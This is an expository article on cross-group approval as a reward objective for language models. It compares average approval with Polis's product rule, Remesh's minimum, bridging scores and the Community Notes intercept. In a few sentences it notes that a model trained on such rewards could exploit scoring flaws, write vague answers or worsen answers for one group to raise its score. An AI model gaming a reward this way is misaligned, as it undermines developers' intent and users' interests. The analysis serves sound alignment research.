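# Cross-group approval as a reward model objective for language model answers

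## Average approval and approval across groups

Cross-group approval is a score for a text that is high only when groups of people who usually disagree all tend to approve of it. Developers usually tune language models towards the answers that human raters prefer on average, and researchers have proposed cross-group approval as another objective. A developer can use the score to choose among several answers that a model has written, or to train the model to write higher-scoring answers.

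The two objectives diverge on questions where people take sides. An answer about immigration or gun control can please most raters but seem slanted to a large minority, and an average can hide this. Methods that treat such disagreement as part of the target rather than as noise are called pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the term covers several aims. One of them, Overton pluralism, is to represent the range of views that people hold on a contested issue. Cross-group approval instead seeks a single answer that each side is willing to accept, though that may turn out to be an answer that lays out the range of views. This work is still mostly research. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied pluralistic methods to broadly available models.

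### Reward models and their two uses

Developers usually tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can follow instructions. Raters then mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. Finally, an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

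A reward model is thus a model trained on human judgements that gives an answer a numerical score. In most cases it is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects that number to the raters' choices:

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the answers that raters chose get high probabilities under this formula (by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded pairs). Adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction the same, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. We therefore can't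 infer from a score of 2 whether people like an answer, only how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out that a pairwise choice also does not record the rater's reason or strength of feeling, or separate what the rater personally likes from what the rater thinks is good for the public.

Once the reward model is fitted, the developer can use it without training the language model further. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This is called reranking, or best-of-n.

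The other use changes the language model itself. In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, again and again. But a reward model only approximates what people think. Lambert describes what happens when the optimization goes off the rails: models repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

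training reward = r − λ · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. The developer estimates it by sampling answers from the new model and averaging the log of the new model's probability for each answer divided by the starting model's. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. The developer also sets λ, which controls how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the starting model. The penalty reduces but does not eliminate overoptimization, in which a predicted score keeps rising while the quantity it is meant to predict stalls or falls.

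### Why pooling favours the larger group

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who did the rating. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual reading, in which the formula describes the choice of a rater drawn at random from the population. If 70% of the raters share an outlook, 70% of the draws come from them, and the score tends to favor the answers they prefer.

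*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. In its example, an imaginary company with a chatbot for college applicants asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little, but low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

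They also prove that, given unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, the pooled score ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule here scores an answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to the other answers on offer. It counts which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income and the rest are low-income students. If the answer drops the grant information, each high-income customer gains 1 unit and each low-income student loses 10. The answer without the information wins 80% of the comparisons, even though it leaves the average customer 1.2 units worse off (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2).

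*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps between two answers whether annotators were divided or largely agreed on which was better. This was true even when the training data included every annotator's label and not just the majority vote. Someone who has only the scores therefore cannot tell a contested answer from a popular one.

The number of people in each group probably doesn't fully explain which groups' opinions a reward model favors. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups and found that the level of agreement depended more on the model than on the group. The models agreed most with people from the American South with lower levels of formal education.

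### One example, three rules

A rater group is a set of raters whom the method treats as one side, and the group approval rate is the share of that group who approve of an answer. Suppose there are 100 raters, 70 in group A and 30 in group B. Group A favours answer P, while answer Q is moderately popular in both groups.

| Answer | Approval in A (70 raters) | Approval in B (30 raters) | Average over all raters | Minimum of the two groups | Product of the two groups |
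|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

P has the higher average approval because 66 people approve of it (63 in A and 3 in B), compared with 60 for Q (42 in A and 18 in B). Q scores higher on the minimum and the product.

A reward model fitted to pairwise choices by the same people would also rank P first. Suppose that raters who approve of only one answer prefer that one, and that everyone else chooses at random. Then 65% of group A and 25% of group B prefer P, or 53% of all raters, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a lead of 0.12 for P. Group B's choices alone would give Q a lead of 1.10, but pooling them with group A's hides most of that preference.

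The result also depends on which raters the developer recruits. P's average falls as group A's share of the raters falls, and when that share is below 62.5%, Q has the higher average even if the approval rates within each group haven't changed. The minimum and the product use only those rates, so they stay the same.

However, moving from P to Q loses 21 approvals in group A and gains only 15 in group B, so fewer people get an answer they approve of. Someone who thinks every rater should count equally could therefore reasonably prefer P. The case for Q assumes that an answer is bad to give to everyone if 27 of the 30 people in one group don't approve of it. This assumption is more plausible for answers about abortion than for whether a recipe should use bullet points.

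Pooling can also favour a compromise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the erasure of minority preferences among the risks of Borda-like pooling, but also notes that the rule can favour an answer that many people rank second, and that adding similar options can change the winner. A small change to the example produces both effects. Suppose everyone in group A prefers P to Q and everyone in group B prefers Q to P, so P wins 70% of the comparisons between them. Suppose two poor answers are then added, which group A ranks last and group B ranks below Q but above P. P still wins 70% of its comparisons. Q wins 30% of its comparisons with P and all of those with the poor answers, an average of about 77%, so Q now ranks first. A pooled reward model can therefore favour an answer acceptable to both groups, but whether it does depends on which other answers happen to be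 in the data.

### From social media feeds to model answers

The idea of deliberately rewarding approval across a divide came from work on social media. Platforms commonly rank posts by how much each will get a user to click, comment or keep watching. People pay attention to threats and attacks, so this ranking rewards divisive posts. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Aviv Ovadya (2022) argued that it therefore pushes politicians and journalists to produce more of them. He proposed that platforms instead reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics. Of two articles about immigration, the feed would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other over the one that leaves readers ranting. He did not propose pushing the other side's posts at people, which some evidence suggests can make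 polarization worse.

Ovadya conceded that academics disagree about how much recommendation systems cause division, and that he knew of no perfect public example of his proposal in use. The closest examples he could find were Birdwatch, the Twitter experiment that later became Community Notes, and the deliberation platforms Polis and Remesh. A follow-up paper, *Bridging Systems*, extended the idea from feeds to tools that collect opinions from many people and to group discussions with a human facilitator. "Bridging" is now the general term for ranking or selecting items by their approval among people who otherwise disagree. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues credit the idea to Ovadya and add that nobody has yet given it a fully rigorous definition.

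Feeds rank posts that people have already written. Ovadya expected ranking to change what people write too, and thought this might matter more than the choice of what to display, but that effect depends on many separate people wanting their posts to rank well. By contrast, a developer can directly train a language model to produce answers that score well. Those answers may be ones that both sides find fair, vague ones that offend nobody, or ones that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

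A newly written answer also has no ratings. A post can collect reactions from real people, but a developer scoring thousands of new answers during training has to predict how each group would react. Predicted approval is therefore different from measured approval, which is what members of each group actually said about an answer. Good predictions on existing answers do not guarantee that people will approve of new answers from a model trained on those predictions.

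### What a designer has to settle

Any method of this kind needs groups, a way to combine their approval, and a use for the resulting score.

Groups can be based on what raters report about themselves, a fixed category such as nationality, or clusters of people with similar past ratings. They are hard to infer later from ordinary preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone do not identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. A developer who kept only anonymous pairwise choices will therefore probably need new data. Even with good records, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues, people's preferences may be too fluid for stable groups, and group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary.

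The approval term is the formula that combines several groups' approval into one score. It can be a minimum or a product, as in the example, or an intercept, which is the part of an item's ratings that remains after a statistical model accounts for the raters' leniency and viewpoints.

Researchers can measure cross-group approval without affecting the model's answers. Using it to rerank answers has some effect, but only on which of the n candidates is chosen. Training on it has the largest effect because it changes which answers the model writes.

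## Polis and Remesh: multiplying group approval rates or taking the lowest

On Polis and Remesh, people answer an open question in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. Both platforms use the votes to find statements that several groups support. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, and Remesh takes the lowest. Both rules put answer Q ahead of answer P in the earlier example. The platforms rank what people have already written and don't train a language model on the scores, so they are useful for seeing how the two rules behave on real votes.

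### How Polis finds groups and scores a comment

Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was a public consultation on how to regulate Uber. Polis shows participants one comment at a time, and they vote agree, disagree or pass. The software stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, with agree recorded as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

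Many cells stay empty because few people vote on every comment. Polis fills each empty cell with that comment's average vote. If six people agreed, two disagreed and two passed, everyone who never saw the comment gets a 0.4. Someone who voted on very few comments therefore has a row made up mostly of averages and looks like a moderate. To limit this, Polis drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments, a cutoff the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary".

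Polis then uses principal component analysis to turn each row into two numbers, which give the participant's position on a flat map. The method preserves as much of the variation between participants as two dimensions allow, so people who vote alike usually end up close together. People who voted on few comments still land too near the centre, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of comments and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 comments, this doubles the distance.

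Polis finds the rater groups by k-means clustering on this map, so people don't have to state their party or religion. The algorithm places k centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of the people assigned to it, and repeats until little changes. To save computation, Polis first makes 100 small clusters and then merges them into two to five large ones. It chooses the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the others.

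Finally, Polis estimates how likely a member of group g is to agree with comment c:

P(g, c) = (1 + agreements in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The score, which the paper calls group-aware consensus, is the product of P(g, c) over all the groups. The formula uses only votes that people cast, so the filled-in averages affect the clusters but not the approval rates. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator gives a group with no votes a rate of 1/2 and pulls rates based on few votes toward 1/2, so three agreements out of three count as 0.8. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does.

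The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says in *Group Informed Consensus* that multiplying the groups' approval rates should let even one small group keep a comment's score down if it is united against the comment. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people and a third of only four. If everyone in the large groups agrees with a comment and all four people in the small group reject it, the comment scores 101/102 × 101/102 × 1/6, or about 0.16. A comment that three-quarters of each group supports scores 0.37, more than twice as high, even though it has 153 supporters rather than 200.

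That may be the right result if the four people belong to a community that the others usually outvote. It is harder to defend if they are near each other on the map only by chance. According to the same page, the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. It also depends on the number of groups, so a comment with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. *Community by Design* (2025) agrees with the purpose of multiplying approval rates but calls the formula "largely ad hoc".

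### How Remesh uses groups chosen in advance

On Remesh the organizers usually choose the groups, and participants answer demographic questions as they join. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, score statement i by the lowest agreement it gets from any of N groups:

bᵢ = min(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …, aᵢN)

They compare this to John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare, but apply it to groups instead of individuals. Their groups also overlap, so one person counts towards an age group, a gender, a religion, a race, an education level and a party, whereas each Polis participant belongs to exactly one cluster.

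No participant can vote on hundreds of statements, so Remesh predicts the missing votes. Its main prediction model combines a language model with a statistical model of how people's votes correlate. The approval rates in the formula are therefore based on both actual and predicted votes.

The team used the score to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Between 250 and 300 Americans discussed each topic on Remesh, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the highest minimum approval across groups into draft clauses. The software ranked the clauses by multiplying how strongly a top statement supported each one by that statement's score. Facilitators picked 7 to 15 clauses, which experts and a second group of participants helped revise.

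About 1,000 new participants then voted on each finished set of guidelines. Support was between 75% and 81% overall, and between 70% and 75% in the least favourable group. These results suggest that the whole process can produce text that many different people accept. But the team did not run a version that ranked statements by average approval, so we don't know how much of the result came from taking the lowest group approval rate.

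The minimum also depends on which groups the organizers list, because adding a group can lower it but never raise it. Republicans were the least supportive group on vaccines, at 72%, against 87% of Democrats. On medical advice, the lowest rate was 70%, shared by women, Black participants, non-religious people and those with no education beyond high school. If the team had listed only political parties, the minimum would have been 72%.

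A long list of groups can rule out good statements. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, found this when using Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A statement could bridge the main divide and still be rejected because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one age group or gender would dislike it. So they also accepted statements that scored well on a version of the Community Notes intercept, which needs no list of groups. A language model distilled the selected statements into joint ones, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final set. Because the participants already worked for peace, the figure is weak evidence of what the Israeli and Palestinian public would accept.

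### Where the minimum and the product disagree

The two formulas often produce similar rankings in practice. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used four Polis datasets with two opinion groups each and found that the lower of the two approval rates closely tracked their product. It also found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its lower approval rate. This is mild evidence against the concern that cross-group approval rewards vagueness, but the people who wrote the statements were not being trained to raise the score, as a language model would be.

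When the groups differ in size, the two formulas give their highest scores to different splits of approval. Blair and colleagues consider 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, and a comment that 60 of them approve. They ask which split of those 60 approvals between the groups would give the comment the highest score.

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, 0.6, which means 42 approvals in the large group and 18 in the small one. Any other division puts one group below 0.6. The product of the rates equals the two approval counts multiplied together and divided by 2,100 (70 × 30). Because the counts sum to 60, their product is largest when each is 30. The approval rates are then 3/7 (about 0.43) and 1, and their product is about 0.43, compared with 0.36 when both rates are 0.6.

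So among comments with 60 approvals, the product is highest for one that everyone in the small group likes and 40 of the 70 people in the large group don't. Each approval raises the small group's rate by 1/30 but the large group's by only 1/70. If the small group had 20 members and the large group 80, the best division of the 60 approvals would be all 20 in the small group and 40 in the large one.

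Blair and colleagues describe the difference as one between proportionality and connectivity. Under proportionality, a comment does best when it has the same approval rate in every group. Connectivity is the number of pairs of approvers from different groups. If 60 approvals are split evenly between two groups, there are 900 such pairs, but if they are split 42 to 18, there are only 756.

For scoring model answers, taking the lowest approval rate seems better to me on this point. A developer who wants both sides to accept an answer should not prefer one that most of the larger side rejects when another has as many supporters overall and 60% approval on both sides. Someone who wants to make up for a minority's weak position elsewhere might still multiply the rates.

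### Replacing one partition with many

Blair and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that Polis and Remesh each score every comment against a single set of groups. People who divide one way over taxes may divide differently over policing or religion, and a comment can bridge one divide without bridging another. If the clusters are based mostly on opinions about taxes, the score will not reflect a bitter dispute about policing.

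Their alternative is to let every comment split the voters. For each comment y, they put the people who approve of y in one group and the people who disapprove in the other. They then check how well comment x does in both groups, and average the results over all the comments:

B(x) = (1/m) Σ b(a₁, a₂; w)

Here m is the number of comments, a₁ is x's approval rate among people who approve of y, a₂ is x's approval rate among people who disapprove of y, and w is the share of voters who approve of y. The function b can be a minimum, a product or something else.

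One of their examples has six voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve of x, and voters 1 and 5 approve of y. If we group the voters by whether they approve of y, x has an approval rate of 1/2 among the two who do and 3/4 among the four who don't. The minimum of these rates is 1/2, and their product is 3/8.

They also prove that every score has this form if it meets three conditions. It must not depend on who the individual voters are, or change when every voter is duplicated. And when two sets of comments are merged, the new score must be the average of the two old ones, weighted by the number of comments in each set. The last condition is the most restrictive, and a designer could reasonably reject it, for instance because they want one very deep divide to count for more than several shallow ones.

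That leaves the choice of b. The plain product has a problem here because it does not depend on the sizes of the groups, which change from split to split. Suppose a comment has 30 approvals on each side. If the sides have 70 and 30 members, the product is 0.43, but if they have 50 each, it is 0.36. All that has changed is which side the people who disapprove are on. Blair and colleagues therefore multiply the product by a factor for group size and call the result pairwise disagreement:

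b = 4w(1 − w) · a₁ · a₂

Both cases now score 0.36. The factor 4w(1 − w) is 1 when a comment splits the voters in half and about 0.08 when it splits them 98 to 2, so comments that nearly everyone agrees on barely affect the average.

The pairwise-disagreement score can also be computed exactly without any groups. For each pair of people who approve of comment x, the calculation uses the share of all comments on which the two voted differently. The score is the sum of these shares, counting each pair once, multiplied by four and divided by the square of the number of voters. A comment scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree about many other comments, which is very close to the ordinary meaning of "bridging".

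For designers who prefer proportionality, they offer the p-mean:

b = (w · a₁ᵖ + (1 − w) · a₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

The designer sets p to 1 or less. At p = 1 the formula gives ordinary average approval, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two group approval rates. At p = 0 it becomes a₁ʷ · a₂^(1−w), a product in which each rate is raised to the power of its group's share of the voters. These exponents are enough to remove the tilt towards the small group. The table applies these formulas to the two ways of dividing 60 approvals.

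| Score for a single split | 42 of 70 and 18 of 30 approve | 30 of 70 and 30 of 30 approve |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all voters | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| p-mean, p = 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| p-mean, p = −1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Averaging over many splits makes the score depend on which comments people submit. If someone submits ten versions of the same comment, the split it creates counts ten times. Off-topic comments add splits that have nothing to do with the question. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove such comments, and suggest giving platitudes less weight. They acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a population with two hostile camps from one with many scattered opinions.

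*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) moves further away from fixed groups by seeking statements with guarantees for every possible subset of voters, including subsets that no clustering algorithm or survey question would identify.

### French elections and a Seattle wage debate

Blair and colleagues tested the scores on data from two French presidential elections, for which researchers had asked thousands of voters which candidates they approved of. They compared pairwise disagreement, the p-mean with p set to minus infinity (which takes the minimum within each split), and their own version of group-aware consensus. They left out the Remesh score because the data had no demographic groups. The data are complete, so differences between the rankings come from the formulas and not from missing votes.

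In 2002, pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. The p-mean and group-aware consensus both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first. He had 30% approval, but his supporters disagreed more about the other candidates. Either choice is defensible, depending on how much approval one would give up for more varied supporters.

The 2007 result is worse for Polis. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47% approval. Polis's group-aware consensus ranked him 11th out of 12 and put Arlette Laguiller first. This ranking is hard to justify, because her approval was lower (43%) and her supporters were more alike. Blair and colleagues attribute it to the particular clusters that k-means found.

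This comparison somewhat favours pairwise disagreement. The researchers measured how varied a candidate's supporters were by how often pairs of them voted differently, and that frequency is one of the two quantities that make up the pairwise-disagreement score. A candidate who leads another on both approval and variety therefore always gets the higher score. The p-mean has no such built-in advantage, so its agreement about Bayrou is more informative.

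They found another sign of trouble while checking their copy of the Polis software against a real conversation with 371 comments. Their scores matched the official ones almost exactly when they used Polis's own clusters, but when they ran k-means themselves, copying the Polis method as closely as they could, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) fell to 0.77. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, so 0.77 means that the two rankings ordered roughly one pair of comments in nine differently. One comment's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results seem to have differed because Polis updates its clusters as votes come in, while the researchers clustered everyone at the end.

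On real platforms, most votes are missing. The median Polis dataset in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, contains 15.5% of the possible votes. To imitate this, Blair and colleagues hid part of the French data, computed each score from the rest and compared the resulting ranking with the same score's ranking on the full data. They repeated this 20 times at each level of missing votes.

When researchers hid votes at random, the rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to the originals, while those from group-aware consensus deteriorated noticeably once more than half the votes were gone. But real votes are not missing at random, because Polis is more likely to show people comments that are new, popular or useful for placing them on the opinion map. When the researchers simulated this, group-aware consensus did much worse. With few votes left, its rankings were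 negatively correlated with those from the full data.

The likely reason is that a small error in the map can move many people into a different cluster, which changes every comment's score at once. The other two scores average over many splits, and for each split they use only people who voted on both comments. The gap was smaller on three datasets with between 60 and 82 voters, where all three scores mostly agreed. The live platform may be more stable than the version tested, because the researchers did not reproduce Polis's gradual updating of clusters. The test also measures only consistency, so a score that ranked the wrong candidate first every time would pass.

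The paper proves that its new scores become accurate given enough voters, but the proof covers the worst case and helps little in practice. For a conversation with 54 comments and 16% of the votes, its formula guarantees an error within 0.1 with 95% confidence only when there are more than a billion voters. The case for using these scores on sparse data therefore rests on the experiments.

Those 54 comments come from a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters. The top comment under group-aware consensus said that customers would have to pay more and might go out less. The top comment under the p-mean said that businesses should not be able to pay less than a living wage, and the top one under pairwise disagreement called the $15 wage a good if imperfect start on income inequality. All three had between 59% and 72% approval. The living-wage comment had higher approval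 and more varied supporters than the one about prices, but it plainly argues for one side. Its high score partly reflects who took part. A developer can use a score computed from votes alone to see that a statement is popular with people who disagree about other things, but not to judge whether it is fair to the side that lost.

### What each formula would reward in training

Suppose a developer could predict each group's approval of any answer and used one of these scores as the reward for a language model. The slope of the score with respect to a group's approval rate is then the rate at which the reward rises as that group's approval increases. For average approval, the slope is the group's share of the raters, so a small increase in approval among a group of 70% always raises the reward more than the same increase among a group of 30%, however low the smaller group's approval is.

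If the reward is the lowest group approval rate, it rises one-for-one with approval in the least approving group and doesn't change with approval in the other groups while their approval stays higher. If an answer has 80% approval in group A and 20% in group B, training would reward a revision that raises B to 21% and cuts A to 50%, because the minimum increases. With 70 members in A and 30 in B, that revision loses 21 approvals in A and gains less than one in B. Approval in A affects the reward only once it falls to B's level, and then the reward increases only if approval rises in both groups.

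When the reward is the product of the approval rates, the slope for a group is the product divided by that group's approval rate. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, the slope is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so a small gain in B raises the reward four times as much as an equal gain in A. The revision above would lower the reward from 0.16 to about 0.105. A one-point gain in B would offset a loss of just under four points in A.

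The product's slopes also get very small when many groups have low approval. With five groups at 30% approval each, raising one group by a point adds only about 0.00008 to the score, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model could easily outweigh that. A developer could instead use the logarithm of the product, which makes the slope for each group 1 divided by its approval rate. Taking the logarithm never changes which answer scores highest, so reranking would be unaffected, but training would change because the same gain in approval would add more to the reward relative to the drift penalty. The logarithm falls without limit as any group's approval approaches zero, so the developer would need a floor, which the added counts in the Polis formula already provide.

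Konya and colleagues had their own reservations about the minimum in 2023. They pointed out that it takes no account of group size and is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment", and suggested a softer version, a weighted average in which group g gets the weight

e^(α(b − a_g)) · s_g^β

where a_g is the group's approval rate, b is the lowest rate of any group, and s_g is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1 this gives average approval, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. In between, a less approving group counts for more, but the others still count for something.

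This compromise may be sensible for ranking human statements, but it has a flaw as a training reward. With α at 5 and β at 0, two groups with approval rates of 0.4 and 0.6 produce a score of 0.454. If the higher rate rises to 0.8 and the other stays the same, the score falls to 0.448, because the more approving group's weight falls faster than its approval rises. With these settings, raising the higher rate lowers the score whenever the gap between the groups is more than about 0.26. A model trained on this reward could therefore score higher by making its answers worse for one group and no better for the other.

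The p-mean allows a similar compromise without this problem. Its slope for a group is the group's share times (b / a_g)^(1−p), where b is now the p-mean score. This slope is positive whenever every group has some approval, so raising any group's approval raises the score. If two equally large groups approve at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a small gain in the less approving group counts 4 times as much as the same gain in the other group at p = 0, and 16 times as much at p = −1.

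## Community Notes: estimating approval that viewpoint does not explain

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), scores notes by cross-group approval. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The programme fits a statistical model to all the ratings at once, without asking raters about their politics or sorting them into clusters as Polis does. One of the fitted numbers is the note's score.

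### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model while the programme was still a pilot in the United States. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The global mean μ measures how favourable ratings are overall. The rater intercept iᵤ measures the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who rates most notes helpful. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are numbers that represent the rater's viewpoint and the viewpoint the note appeals to. Their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note's score is its intercept iₙ, the part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain.

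*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the global mean and the average rater's intercept were both 0.17 in data from January 2025. For a note with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.6, the model predicts a rating of 0.74 from a rater with an average intercept and a factor of +0.5 (0.17 + 0.17 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5), but only 0.14 if the rater's factor is −0.5. For a note with an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0, it predicts 0.74 from both raters. The first rater's predicted rating is the same for both notes, so only the second rater's distinguishes them.

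The factors have no preset meaning. The model learns each rater's position from past ratings, and people who rate alike end up close together on a continuous scale, with no boundary between camps. On X, the scale usually corresponds to political orientation. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of every factor leaves all the predictions the same.

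To fit the model, a computer searches for the values that minimize this sum over all recorded ratings:

Σ [ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 · (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 · (fᵤ² + fₙ²) ]

The first term is the prediction error. The other two are penalties that pull every number towards zero unless a larger value fits the ratings sufficiently better. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors because Twitter thought that showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. If shared viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain a note's good ratings, explaining them by viewpoint usually adds a smaller penalty, so the model uses viewpoint first.

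Wojcik and colleagues fitted the model twice. After the first round they dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with authors of too many poorly rated notes. This removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. The final score therefore reflects approval among people who tend to agree with the outcome. *Community Notes by X*, an independent walk-through of the algorithm, objects that under this filter raters must give their honest opinion and predict everyone else's at the same time.

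A note with a final intercept of at least 0.40 counted as helpful, and one at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful. Notes in between kept the label "needs more ratings". According to Selvam and colleagues, 0.40 is still the usual threshold for showing a note.

### What the intercept rewards when there are two sides

Suppose that a note's raters all have a rater factor of +1 or −1, that they are equally lenient (so the rater intercepts are zero), and that there are no penalties. Let a₁ be the approval rate among raters at +1 and a₂ the rate among those at −1. Fitting the model to one note then means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with rater factor on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note factor, and the line's height at zero minus μ is the note intercept.

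The prediction error at each position is smallest when the line passes through the average rating there. A straight line can pass through any two points, so it matches both averages exactly:

iₙ + fₙ = a₁ − μ
iₙ − fₙ = a₂ − μ

Adding the equations and halving the result gives

iₙ = (a₁ + a₂) / 2 − μ

The note intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the same constant for every note. The average doesn't depend on how many raters each side has, so 1,000 people at +1 count as much as ten at −1. The table compares this score with the others, with μ set to zero, for P and Q from the earlier example and a third text, R, which everyone on one side and 30% of the other approve of.

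| Text | Approval at +1 and −1 | Note intercept | Minimum | Product | Average if the sides have 70 and 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Q | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| R | 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The intercept, the minimum and the product all rank Q above P, but only the intercept ranks R above Q. Under the intercept, a 40-point gain in approval on one side outweighs a 30-point loss on the other, however unpopular the text already is with the losing side. The intercept stops a large group from deciding the ranking by numbers alone, but it doesn't require the two sides to approve equally.

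On X, the height of the threshold does much of that work. When the two sides supply equal numbers of ratings, the 2022 penalty divides the intercept by 1.15. If we take 0.17 for both the global mean and the raters' leniency, a note reaches 0.40 only when

((a₁ + a₂) / 2 − 0.34) / 1.15 ≥ 0.40

which means that the two approval rates must average at least 0.80. Even a note that one side likes unanimously then needs 60% approval on the other. R scores 0.27 and Q 0.23, so X would show neither. A developer who used the intercept as a reward for a language model, and simply pushed it up, would lose this protection. The reward would rise by half a point for each point of approval gained on either side, so training would favour whichever side was easier to please.

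The derivation also takes the positions +1 and −1 as given, but the real model has to learn them. The ratings alone can't locate zero, because adding 0.2 to every rater's factor and subtracting 0.2 · fₙ from every note's intercept changes the scores but not the predictions. Only the penalties determine where zero lies. The penalty on rater factors alone would put it at the average rater's position. If the population splits 70 to 30 and the sides are two units apart, the larger side is then at +0.6 and the smaller at −1.4, and the height of the line at zero is 0.7 · a₁ + 0.3 · a₂, which is ordinary average approval in the whole population. The penalty on note intercepts pulls zero away from that point, so the real weights depend on the data. The claim that group size drops out is therefore safe only for the mix of people who rated a particular note, since the mix in the whole programme can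 still affect the score.

### When most of a note's raters are on one side

If every rater of a note has a factor of +1, the ratings determine only the sum of the note's intercept and factor, and without penalties the model could divide that sum between them in any way. The penalties make it attribute most of the approval to viewpoint. Under the 2022 weights, about 16% of the raters' average rating (after subtracting μ and leniency) goes into the intercept and 81% into the factor. So even if all of them rate the note "helpful", its intercept is only about 0.11, far below the threshold.

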